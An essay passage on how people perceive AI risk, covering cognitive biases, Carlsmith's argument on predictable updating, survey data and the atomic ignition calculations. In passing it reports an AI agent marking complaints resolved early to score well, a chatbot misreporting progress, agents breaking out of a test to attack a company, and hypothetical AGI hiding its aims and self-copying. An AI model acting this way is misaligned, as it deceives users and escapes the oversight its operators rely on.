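Projecting human traits onto a machine can also make it seem safer. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a study of AI systems that help people make decisions, people who saw a system as humanlike tended to trust its competence more and therefore to see less risk in it, especially if they knew little about the subject. This could leave them feeling safe with a system that makes severe factual errors. Emotional trust, by contrast, went with slightly higher perceived risk. Someone who assumes a courteous AGI means well, because courteous people usually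 do, would be making a similar mistake about its intentions.

The opposite error is to overlook that a machine can pursue a goal without having human feelings or wanting anything as a person does. The translator might make this error by calling the machine just a tool. A system behaves in a goal-directed way if it keeps reaching a certain result and finds another way when something blocks the first one. A chess program does this when its opponent stops an attack.

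Mittal and colleagues collected a Reddit user's account of a more troubling case. A company measured its AI agent by how quickly it resolved customers' complaints, and the agent began to mark complaints as resolved before the customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. An employee who did this might be lazy or afraid of losing her job. The agent needn't have been either to find a way of scoring well that its owners hadn't intended. Someone watching for resentment or ambition would miss this kind of behaviour, and so would someone who was sure that tools can't have goals.

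Experts disagree about this too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts. Some were familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Of these, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals or drives, compared with 41% of the others. The gap was wider on whether people can always just turn an AI off. Of the experts familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

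Some experts may have stopped calling AI a tool after learning more, but others may have skipped the reading because they already thought AI was a tool, so a lack of reading may not explain their view. Knowing an argument well also doesn't mean the argument is sound.

### Stories that seem likelier than their parts

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations.

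An invasion followed by a suspension can't be more probable than a suspension, because it includes one. But forecasters' average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for both events together and only 0.14% for a suspension. The effect was weaker for a large fall in American oil consumption, which they put at 0.22%, or 0.36% when it was combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction fallacy. They suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are together. The correct calculation is

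$$P(\text{cause and effect}) = P(\text{cause}) \times P(\text{effect, given the cause})$$

Suppose there is a 1% chance of an invasion, and a 40% chance of a suspension if it happens. The probability of both is then 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4%. If there is also a 0.2% chance of a suspension without an invasion, the total probability of a suspension is 0.6%. A forecaster who focuses on the 40% will tend to overestimate the chance that both happen.

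The forecasters' error is partly excusable because each group saw only one version. No individual contradicted himself, and an analyst who hadn't thought of Poland could reasonably raise his estimate when the question mentioned it. But Tversky and Kahneman also found the error when people could compare both statements. They asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. In another version, the man over 55 was not the man who might have had the heart attack, which removed the link between age and heart attacks, and the error rate fell to 29%.

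In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky applies the Istanbul result to predictions about the future. He suggests that futurists may produce detailed and very plausible histories, and that people may accept a whole set of unsupported claims because a few central ones sound strong. In a story about an AI catastrophe, for example, an AGI might hide its aims, copy itself to other computers, earn money and hire people who don't know whom they work for. If the story has six steps and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole story has a probability of $0.8^6$, or 26%. A hopeful story with six such steps, in which AGI arrives slowly and governments pass good laws in time, has the same probability, yet either story could feel like the most natural way for things to go.

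Multiplying the steps of one story can also make people too relaxed. Tversky and Kahneman warn that those who think in scenarios underrate outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Suppose AGI could go badly wrong in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance. The probability that at least one of them happens is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Showing that a particular story of catastrophe is improbable doesn't show that catastrophe is improbable. People who think everything has to go wrong in sequence tend to multiply the probabilities, while people who think any one of many failures would be enough tend to add them. The two groups can look at the same list of dangers and reach very different estimates. Tversky and Kahneman advise against relying on scenarios to judge how probable something is, but think they are useful for stimulating the imagination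 and showing that something is feasible, which is partly why planners use them in exercises.

### Reading about a risk and living with it

Parents who read about the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough may learn that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. Their doctor knows the same figure but also remembers thousands of children who were fine. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, thinks this difference helps explain why doctors and parents sometimes disagree about vaccination. People give a rare event different weight depending on whether they learned about it from a description or from experience. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap.

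In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested how 100 students at the Technion in Haifa made risky choices. Each student faced three of six problems. One problem offered a choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and otherwise no loss. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Each point was worth two cents.

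Half the students read a description of the options, while the other half saw only two buttons, one for each option. Pressing a button showed an outcome drawn at random from that option. Students could press both buttons as often as they liked, for free, before choosing one option to play for real money.

Of the students who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. The readers chose as if the rare loss mattered more than its 10% probability warranted, and the button pressers chose as if it mattered less. A rare prize also attracted readers more. Given the choice between a 10% chance of winning 32 points and a certain 3 points, 48% of readers gambled, compared with 20% of button pressers.

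The main reason is that people stopped pressing early. The median student pressed about 15 times per problem, or roughly seven times for each button. Seven presses have a 48% chance of never producing an outcome with a 10% probability ($0.9^7$). Of the 25 students who sampled the gamble with the rare loss, 12 saw the loss less often than its probability predicts. All 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent outcomes. The later half of their samples predicted 75% of their choices, while the earlier half predicted only 59%.

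Many researchers have since run similar experiments. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap averaged 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how they measured it, much smaller than in the gamble just described. When people could sample for as long as they liked, they missed at least one possible outcome in about a third of cases.

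People who learned from experience weren't reasoning badly. When their samples had missed an outcome, they chose the option that had the better average in those samples 89% of the time. They would often have chosen well if their samples had been accurate.

Some researchers therefore think that unrepresentative samples explain the whole gap. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, attribute this view to Fox and Hadar and argue against it. Wulff and colleagues also found a gap when people's samples closely matched the true probabilities, though they think the evidence about how people weigh rare events is mixed. If the translator's only problem is her sample, her brother can correct it by telling her what she missed. But if people also underweight rare events they have seen, she could watch an AI do something seriously wrong and still give it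 too little weight.

### False comfort and too much fear

The translator knows AI mostly from using it, while her brother has only read about AGI. Suppose the AI she uses does something seriously harmful on one working day in a thousand. The chance that she sees no such harm in 750 working days is $0.999^{750}$, or 47%. She could honestly report that it never happens, even though a million people using the AI as she does would see about a thousand cases each working day.

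Her sample may be worse than this suggests, because she can miss a harmful act even when it happens in front of her. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, 15 of the 17 users asked about it reported that an agent had deferred to them against the evidence, but only one of 14 reported that an agent had exposed private information. Users also thought the failures they rated most severe were the hardest to notice. A long, uneventful record with AI may therefore be least informative about the most severe failures.

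Regular users may grow comfortable with generative AI. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports that proficient users had more positive opinions of it than casual users. Experience may have reassured them, perhaps wrongly, but people who like AI from the start are also more likely to become proficient at it.

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes people who felt that AI had increased what they could do. Even serious errors didn't significantly change how they used it. One participant, Rhonda, relied on a chatbot that repeatedly told her a task was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before a meeting and almost embarrassed her in front of investors. She still felt that AI had raised her from 60% of her potential to over 80%.

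Rhonda may have been too forgiving, or she may have sensibly decided that the help was worth an occasional disaster. Other users kept using AI though they had never trusted it, so continued use doesn't show that a person feels safe. People can also be wrong about whether AI has helped them. The developers in METR's study thought it had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

Her brother may have the opposite problem. Explaining how a superintelligence could kill everyone takes several pages, whether the probability is 20% or 0.2%. If her brother responds to those pages like the students who read about the gamble, he may give the danger more weight than the writer's probability warrants, assuming the writer gives one.

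Weber points out that people who learn from experience worry too little about rare events on average, but too much just after one has happened, because they give more weight to recent events. If the translator's AI sent a client's confidential contract to a stranger tomorrow, she might go from worrying too little to worrying too much. Neither her earlier calm nor her new alarm would be a good guide to AGI.

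### How far AGI resembles a gamble

The experimenters set the odds of the gamble, so they could tell whether the students gave a rare loss too much weight. But nobody knows the odds of a catastrophe from AGI. The brother might give the danger more weight than his reading justifies and still fear it too little, if what he read was too optimistic.

An AI catastrophe might not be rare by the definition Hertwig and colleagues used, which was a probability of 20% or less. They call that limit somewhat arbitrary. Scott Alexander estimated a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction. Prospect theory, the usual theory of how people choose between described gambles, holds that they overweight small probabilities but underweight large ones. Someone who accepts Alexander's estimate therefore can't assume that reading about the risk has made her overreact.

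The gap also depends on the options. Wulff and colleagues found a gap of about 20 percentage points when one option was certain, and only about 7.5 when both were risky. A decision about AGI is more like the second case because, as Tyler Cowen argued, going without AI has dangers too. Descriptions of distant dangers also don't always frighten people. Weber argues that most people worry too little about global warming, partly because they know it through abstract statistics about the future.

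The biggest difference is that the students were sampling the same gamble they would later play, so one who had kept pressing would eventually have seen the 32-point loss. The translator is sampling present AI, not the systems the warning is about.

People can partly remedy this for AI systems they already use. Wulff and colleagues cite research in which people often chose best when they had both a description and experience. The translator could read reports of failures that other users have had, and her brother could spend a month doing real work with AI. For a superintelligence, they would have only descriptions.

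## Whether to wait until the danger feels real

The translator might accept that she has only descriptions of superintelligence and still put off worrying. She tells her brother that if AI is going to become dangerous, she will see it happening and can start worrying then.

Many people seem to wait until the danger feels real without having chosen to. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a pattern he noticed around the release of GPT-4. People who weren't worried about AI try a new model, find it better than the last one, and become much more afraid of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. This makes sense if they didn't expect AI to improve so soon. But if they did expect it, they learned little from trying the new model, and Carlsmith thinks they should already have been worried.

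### The soldier and the scan

Carlsmith first heard about the danger from AI at a picnic in 2013. He laughed and asked if it was like the film *I, Robot*. After reading more, he decided the argument was strong enough to take seriously, but the danger still didn't feel real. He pictured charred cities and poisoned ash when he thought about nuclear war, but almost nothing when he thought about AI. For a while he took this as a warning that the argument might be wrong, since people sometimes sense a mistake before they can explain it.

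He came to trust that warning less after thinking about cases where it fails. A young man who enlists at the start of a war will say, if asked, that the trenches will be horrible and that some of his friends will probably die. But he says it among flags and proud relatives, and he is shocked when he gets to the front, even though the war is no worse than he predicted. Similarly, everyone knows they will die. A patient whose doctor shows her a scan and gives her a few months learns roughly when she will die, but she may also react as though she had only just found out that she was mortal.

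Feeling calm about death is not evidence that a person will live forever. Katja Grace, whose war example Carlsmith borrows, says that "Abstraction is a thing about your mind, and not the world." In her view, calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935. A possible war four years away feels unreal whether or not it is coming, so the feeling is almost no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

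Carlsmith still thinks a gut feeling can be a useful signal, but his own has a poor record on AI. In April 2023 he opened *Generative Agents*, a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a small simulated town and invited one another to a Valentine's Day party. He immediately felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself. Yet a year earlier he would already have been almost sure that he would see something like this one day, and a friend had since told him to expect it.

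### An average over future credences

The mathematical part of the essay rests on the rule that the manager followed when she checked her batch of invoices. A person's credence today must equal the average of the credences she might have after seeing some new evidence, with each one weighted by how likely she thinks it is:

$$\text{credence now} = \sum_i P(\text{evidence}_i) \times \text{credence after evidence}_i$$

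Carlsmith's example is GPT-6, which in 2023 was a distant prospect. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", whatever that means to him. If it is, he would put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. His credence today should be

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.42$$

But GPT-6 is years off, and he doesn't feel much when he thinks about it. So when someone asks him to imagine a scary smart GPT-6, he says 20%, and he still says 10% for the other case. These figures give 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 18%. Then GPT-6 arrives, it is as smart as he expected, and his estimate rises to 50%.

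Becoming more worried was not his mistake. A consistent person who started at 42% would also have had an 80% chance of rising to 50%. His mistake was to say 20% about a situation in which he would in fact believe 50%. Someone could exploit it with a bet. He agrees today that if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, he will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens. He expects to make a profit, since he thinks the ticket will be worth $20. When the time comes he thinks it is worth $50, and he has to sell it for $30 anyway. (Nobody could collect on such a ticket after an extinction, so the bet only illustrates the inconsistency.)

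The translator can try this on her own policy. Suppose she would be frightened if an AI deliberately hid a mistake from her. If she thinks there is a 40% chance of this in the next five years, and that it would raise her credence in a catastrophe to 30%, her credence should already be at least 12% while she waits, not near zero.

### How large a rise a person can expect

The averaging rule also limits how likely a person can think it is that she will become much more worried. Call her present credence $p$, and let $q$ be the chance that her credence ever reaches $x$ times $p$. Suppose she plans to stop looking at evidence as soon as that happens. If it happens, she stops at $xp$ or higher. If it never happens, she ends up somewhere between zero and $xp$. The average over both cases still has to be $p$, so

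$$p \ge q \times xp, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad q \le \frac{1}{x}$$

Someone who puts the danger at 1% should think it at most 50% likely that she will ever put it at 2%, and at most 10% likely that she will ever put it at 10%. If she thinks the next big model will probably take her to 5%, her real estimate is already above 1%.

The rule allows people to predict the direction in which they will probably change their minds, though it is sometimes taken to forbid this. Carlsmith explains why with an example he got from Grace. Someone is going down a river in a boat. She thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there isn't one, she will pass a sign after a mile that says so. If there is a waterfall, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill her. Her credence that she will die is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. After a mile it will probably rise to 10%, because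 she will probably see no sign. If she does see the sign, it will fall to zero.

She can therefore predict with 80% confidence that she will become more worried about something that will probably not happen. The rule allows no more than 80%, because a rise from 8% to 10% is a 1.25-fold increase and 1/1.25 is 80%. If she jumps to 50% after passing the spot where the sign should be, she needs some further reason for it.

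Some calm views about AI are like this. A person might think that AGI will probably arrive in the next few decades, that it will probably turn out fine, and that nobody will be able to tell until late. She should expect her worry to rise gradually as AGI gets closer and to fall afterwards. But this holds only if she can't get early evidence of how dangerous AGI will be. If dangerous systems would show signs of danger early, she should expect any signs to appear soon, and to be reassured if none do. Carlsmith thinks that in most situations, someone who believes a claim is false should expect the evidence to make her surer that it is false. A sceptic who expects to get steadily more worried, and can't explain this by a lack of early signs or something similar, should ask whether she is really a sceptic.

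### How Carlsmith gave up his own estimate

Carlsmith is partly writing about himself. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he broke an argument for catastrophe into premises and gave each a probability, arriving at a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Soon after publishing the paper, he decided the number was too low.

He had also given a 65% probability to people building the relevant kind of AI by 2070. Nearly all of the risk came from that possibility, so his 5% implied a risk of 5/65, or about 8%, if people did build it. He was therefore predicting that if he one day saw machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, perhaps billions of them, he would feel about 92% confident that things would be fine. But when he asked himself how he would actually feel, he expected to be very scared.

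He more than doubled his estimate. By his own rule, he should have thought in 2021 that he had less than a 50% chance of ever doing so. He considers whether he had seen enough alarming evidence since then to justify the increase, but concludes that his earlier estimate was simply wrong. He advises other people in this position to say "oops" and move to whatever number now seems right, rather than keep it low for consistency.

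That is sensible advice, but it limits how the rule can be used against anyone. The rule describes a person who has already worked out everything that follows from what she knows and then learns something new. Carlsmith seems to have changed his mind largely by thinking again about what he already knew. If someone's credence rises more than the rule would lead her to expect, it may have been too low before or may be too high now, and the arithmetic doesn't show which.

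### The passenger who is afraid of flying

The argument also works only if the later, frightened estimate is the better one. Carlsmith raises this problem. A man with a phobia of flying knows that once he is on the plane, he will think a crash much more likely than he does now. He should not raise his estimate now because of that. The average should include only credences that a person expects to reach by responding sensibly to evidence, and the man doesn't expect to reach his estimate on the plane that way.

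Carlsmith calls this a judgement call. He tends to trust his future self about AI, because that self will have seen much more. He also trusts people who are close to a thing to understand what it means. He says he trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty is, though a journalist may have accurate casualty figures.

This comparison helps him less than he suggests. The probability of a catastrophe is more like the journalist's figure than the soldier's understanding. If Lewis was right about Mary, finding out what something is like doesn't rule out any way the world might be, so it can't justify a higher credence by itself. The passenger learns what turbulence feels like, but not how often planes crash. Someone who meets a superintelligence would learn what that feels like, but she might also discover that it lies to the people testing it, and she could tell that to people who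 have never met one.

A person who expects to be frightened later can therefore ask what she would know then that she doesn't know now. If she would know that the machine lies to its testers, she can estimate how likely that is and include it in her average today. If the only difference is that the machine would be in front of her, she may be in the same position as the passenger.

Carlsmith replies that encountering a thing can make people use knowledge they already had. He had always known that people would one day be able to talk to clever machines, but he had never pictured it until he spoke to one aloud and it answered in a human-sounding voice. Nothing about the conversation should have surprised him. Imagining it properly beforehand would have had the same effect, and he recommends trying to do so. But an imagined disaster, like a novel, will mostly remind a person of the evidence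 that fits it. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum could not identify Carlsmith's thesis, but liked the essay as an account of "lived experience" and had felt the same kind of shift when trying ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Carlsmith applies the principle in both directions. If his future self looks at an AGI and finds that it isn't so scary after all, he thinks his present self should take that seriously too, rather than dismiss it as bias. But people also get used to things, and calm that comes from familiarity is no better as evidence than the passenger's panic. Carlsmith notes that when a machine does something that once seemed alarming, it happens in an ordinary world where he is wearing the same old socks and still has back pain.

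### People who distrust the numbers

The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Under the 1/x rule, he should think there is at most a one in 10,000 chance that his estimate will ever reach 0.2%, and at most a one in 50,000 chance that it will ever reach 1%. So if GPT-6 impressed him enough to raise his estimate to 1%, he should have been almost certain beforehand that nothing would raise it that far.

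But Thorstad has since called his figure too generous, and he doubts that anyone can estimate AI risk by a sound method. The rule can't apply to a person who has no credence. Carlsmith is sympathetic up to a point. He imagines a woman being pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10<sup>50</sup>, thinks for a second, and changes it to one in 10<sup>40</sup>. It would be silly to say she had changed her mind by a factor of ten billion, since she never had either number in her head and answered only to be polite.

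He doesn't think AI risk is like the potato, and much of his argument doesn't depend on exact figures. Suppose a sceptic says he will worry when a respected journal publishes the case for catastrophe. If he thinks there is a 10% chance of that in the next ten years, and that it would raise his probability of catastrophe to 1%, his probability should already be at least 0.1%. If he refuses to give figures, he can still say whether such an article would astonish him. If it would worry him but not astonish him, he already has some reason to worry. Someone might reply that no evidence could support a probability of any size, which is consistent, but then they can't also say that the risk is tiny.

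The rule also applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe gives survival one chance in 10,000, so she should think there is at most a 1% chance that her estimate will ever rise to one in 100. If she expects that researchers will probably make an encouraging discovery, she can't be that sure now. Carlsmith remembers hearing a worried person say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. This violates the averaging rule, because if a failed safety test would raise his credence in catastrophe, a passed one has to lower it.

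A pass may not lower the probability of danger by much, however. Suppose a dangerous system would fail a certain test 10% of the time and a safe one 1% of the time. A failure multiplies the odds of danger by 10, while a pass multiplies them by 90/99, or about 0.91. A pessimist who thinks dangerous systems would usually behave well can fairly treat one pass as weak evidence of safety. But the evidence from passing many independent tests adds up, and the pessimist has to count it.

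Some people's estimates go up and down with their mood, as Carlsmith says his do. The 1/x rule allows a few large swings, but not regular ones. A person at 20% can be at most two-thirds sure of ever reaching 30%, and a person at 30% can be at most seven-eighths sure of ever getting back to 20%, so the chance of ten such round trips is at most (2/3 × 7/8)<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.5%. Anyone who expects to swing like this every week is not responding to new evidence. Grace suggests that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so each mood reflects a different part. If so, neither the estimates made on good days nor those made on bad days deserve special trust.

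### What it can cost to make a danger vivid

Carlsmith warns that it isn't always healthy or productive to make horrible things vivid. A student who read his essay had already experienced this. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, the student writes that about six months earlier, the fact that he would die had started to feel real to him, and so had his intellectual beliefs about AI. He became depressed and lost much of his motivation to work. He put off exams, ran his university's effective altruism group badly, and cared less about helping others and more about his own survival.

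He also lists benefits, mainly that he examined his beliefs about AI more closely. He gives reasons why other people might fare better. He has a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder that involves rumination, he had other troubles at the time, and he had always been good at acting on beliefs that he didn't feel, so he had little to gain from feeling them.

Carlsmith replied that how to handle such feelings in practice is a separate question from what they show about the world. The student's experience suggests that the two questions are not so easy to separate. The student thought his opinions about AI safety had improved somewhat but that he had become a less clear thinker, and he concluded that feeling these beliefs had, on balance, made him worse at forming true ones. This is one person's report about himself, but if fear can spoil judgement, anyone who imagines a catastrophe to correct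 an estimate should probably first write down the old estimate and the reasons for it.

### After GPT-6

Now that GPT-6 Astra is out, people can compare how they feel with how they expected to feel. The facts surprised some of them. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about the future of AI, predicted in mid-January what AI would be able to do that year. By early March, its forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time already looked too low. People who made similar forecasts had good reason to change their minds when those forecasts turned out wrong, and if that made them more worried, they were not making the mistake Carlsmith describes.

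*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is closer to what he had in mind. The writer works for an AI safety organisation, had read about the danger for years, and put the chance of catastrophe at between 5% and 15%, but never quite believed it. The idea that an AI might break out of a lab during an evaluation seemed ridiculous. Then, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. The writer now thinks we are heading for a serious loss of control unless society responds, and is relieved to no longer feel deep down that "as nothing like this has ever happened, it never will."

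Someone who thought a breakout was ridiculous should change her mind when one happens, so part of this shift was a response to evidence. But she should also have noticed earlier that her beliefs were hard to reconcile. If many routes to catastrophe involve a breakout, she could hardly dismiss breakouts as ridiculous and keep the 15%, unless she thought most of the danger came from other routes.

The writer had used the latest models a great deal, though not yet Astra, and found their answers more thoughtful and ethical than most people's. The danger came to feel real through reading about what other people's agents had done, not through using the models. Someone who replied to the post said that a report by METR had the same effect. The translator is waiting to see something frightening at her own desk, but these two people felt the danger after reading about things that happened on other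 people's computers.

### Whether the public became more worried

If people generally start to worry only after they encounter stronger systems, repeated surveys should show concern rising as the systems improve. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

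| Year | All adults | Under 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% |

Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known, then held steady for three years while AI improved greatly. Among people under 30, it kept rising. But the question is about daily life, so people could answer it while thinking only of their job or their children's homework.

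Surveys about extinction show no steady rise in concern either. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. When YouGov (2023) asked again in November, 43% said so. The trade site MarketingProfs reports 36% from a YouGov survey in late 2024, and YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June.

Astra and the Hugging Face attack don't seem to have changed opinion much so far. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but its question differed from YouGov's, so the two figures aren't comparable. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives, little changed since March. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey covered in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans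 say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The survey sampled 1,277 people, so a rise that small could be chance.

These figures are at best a rough test of Carlsmith's idea. An average can stay flat while many people change their minds in opposite directions, and someone can be concerned about an outcome she thinks unlikely. The jump in 2023 might also have come from the news rather than from contact with AI. The share of Britons naming AI as a top threat to human survival rose by ten points that year, and YouGov (2023) points out that prominent researchers had just signed a public warning about extinction. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), is mostly afraid that self-driving trucks will take his job, and he brought up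 *The Terminator* when he turned to the larger danger.

According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 51% of American adults did not use chatbots in February 2026, so they had no direct contact with them to base an opinion on, while 24% used them daily. People who use AI tend to like it more. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 51% of those who used it at least weekly expected it to be good for society, compared with 26% of the whole public. But people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more worried about extinction than others, at 49% against 36% in the late 2024 survey. Neither comparison shows that use or knowledge changed anyone's mind, since people choose how much they use AI and read about it. And although most young adults use chatbots, their concern has kept rising.

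One survey comes close to measuring the gap between believing in a danger and feeling it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of American voters thought AI would likely drive humanity extinct, while only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Nearly everyone in the first group left AI off their list. Some of them may be like the young man among the flags, who says his friends will die but doesn't yet feel it. Others may think no politician can do anything about AI, or may have given a quick answer to a question they had never considered.

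## What theory and analogy can establish

Whether or not the danger from superintelligence feels real, people need some way to estimate how large it is, and they have no earlier superintelligences to study. Physicists faced a similar problem in 1942, before any atomic bomb had exploded, when one of them suggested that a bomb might set the air on fire. They calculated that it would not, and they were right. But in 1954 a new bomb turned out to be more than twice as powerful as scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had calculated.

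### Setting fire to the air

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that in the summer of 1942, a group led by Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller was studying whether a fission bomb, which splits heavy atoms, could set off fusion, which joins light ones. Teller noticed that the explosion would produce heat unprecedented on Earth. If that heat made atoms in the air or the sea fuse, the energy released might fuse more atoms, until the fire had covered the planet. Even a single test could do this. Oppenheimer's superior, Arthur Compton, later recalled thinking it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take such a chance.

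Teller took his worry to colleagues including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Their calculations soon convinced the group, Teller included, that a runaway fire was impossible. The best-known version of the calculations is a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, after the first bomb had gone off, so it may not match the wartime reasoning exactly.

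The report compares the rate at which hot air gains energy from fusing nuclei with the rate at which it loses energy as radiation from its electrons, which escapes because air is transparent. The fire can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concentrated on the reaction they feared most, between two nitrogen nuclei, and chose the more dangerous figure wherever they were unsure. For example, they assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would fuse every time they collided hard enough. Even so, the loss exceeded the gain at every temperature.

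At lower temperatures the energy lost was thousands of times larger than the energy produced. Near 100 billion degrees it was only about 1.6 times larger, but to start a fire at that temperature, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than 100 metres wide, which was far beyond any bomb they could foresee. They still admitted that the air might burn in some more complicated way they hadn't considered, and that they lacked good experimental data. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require water with twenty times its actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons (one megaton equals a million tons of TNT).

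In 1942 nobody had experienced a nuclear explosion, but physicists had studied how electrons radiate and how nuclei repel each other, and they had a theory that connected this knowledge to the explosion. The translator's brother can accept this, because he denies only that lived experience is evidence about superintelligence, and a good theory lets people apply other evidence to situations no one has been in.

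### The bomb that was too big

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, Los Alamos detonated a new kind of fusion bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. Scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

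The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction. The fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7, and they supposedly counted on the first and treated the second as inert, but lithium-7 produced a lot of energy. Ord repeats this account and takes it as a warning that scientists who could overlook a reaction in 1954 could also have overlooked one when they decided that the air wouldn't burn.

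Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, reject this account, which would otherwise be a perfect example of a calculation that failed because its theory was incomplete. Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, agree that the designers knew little about lithium-7. A paper published on the day of the test estimated how readily it turns into tritium, a fusion fuel, at about a seventh of the modern figure, partly because the paper covered only one of the ways this can happen. But when Los Alamos scientists simulated the explosion with modern software, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore, using that laboratory's own software, got a similar result. Bates and Chadwick suspect a fault elsewhere, perhaps in the equations that describe how the bomb's materials behave under extreme conditions, and they think the real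 reason may never be fully understood.

The lithium story probably lasted because its cause fits its effect so well, which is also why the forecasters in Istanbul found the invasion of Poland so persuasive. The corrected version is more worrying, because experts made an error of more than 100% and seventy years later their successors can't say where it was. If the designers had merely forgotten one reaction, later scientists could protect themselves by checking for missing reactions.

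Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe the general problem. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The underlying theory might be wrong, the model might leave out something that matters, or someone might have made a slip in the arithmetic. The full probability has to include those cases:

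$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{sound}) \, P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{flawed}) \, P(\text{flawed})$$

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed, and a one in 100 chance of disaster if it is, the total chance of disaster is about one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the calculated figure, almost all of it due to the possibility of a mistake. Adding decimal places to the calculation would not help, but a second team working independently could help a great deal. Ord regrets that wartime secrecy ruled out any external review of the ignition calculation. He suggests that the project could at least have set up a group to look for the strongest arguments against going ahead.

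The ignition calculation was also easier to get right in one respect. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that one quantity was larger than another, so they could use a pessimistic value for every doubtful figure and still reach an answer. The designers of Castle Bravo needed the actual yield, so an error in either direction would make their answer wrong. A twofold error would have eliminated the safety factor of 1.6 near 100 billion degrees, but it would still have left a large margin at lower temperatures, where the factor was in the thousands. However, pessimistic values don't protect against a danger that the theory omits, so the reliability of a calculation like this depends on how complete its theory is.

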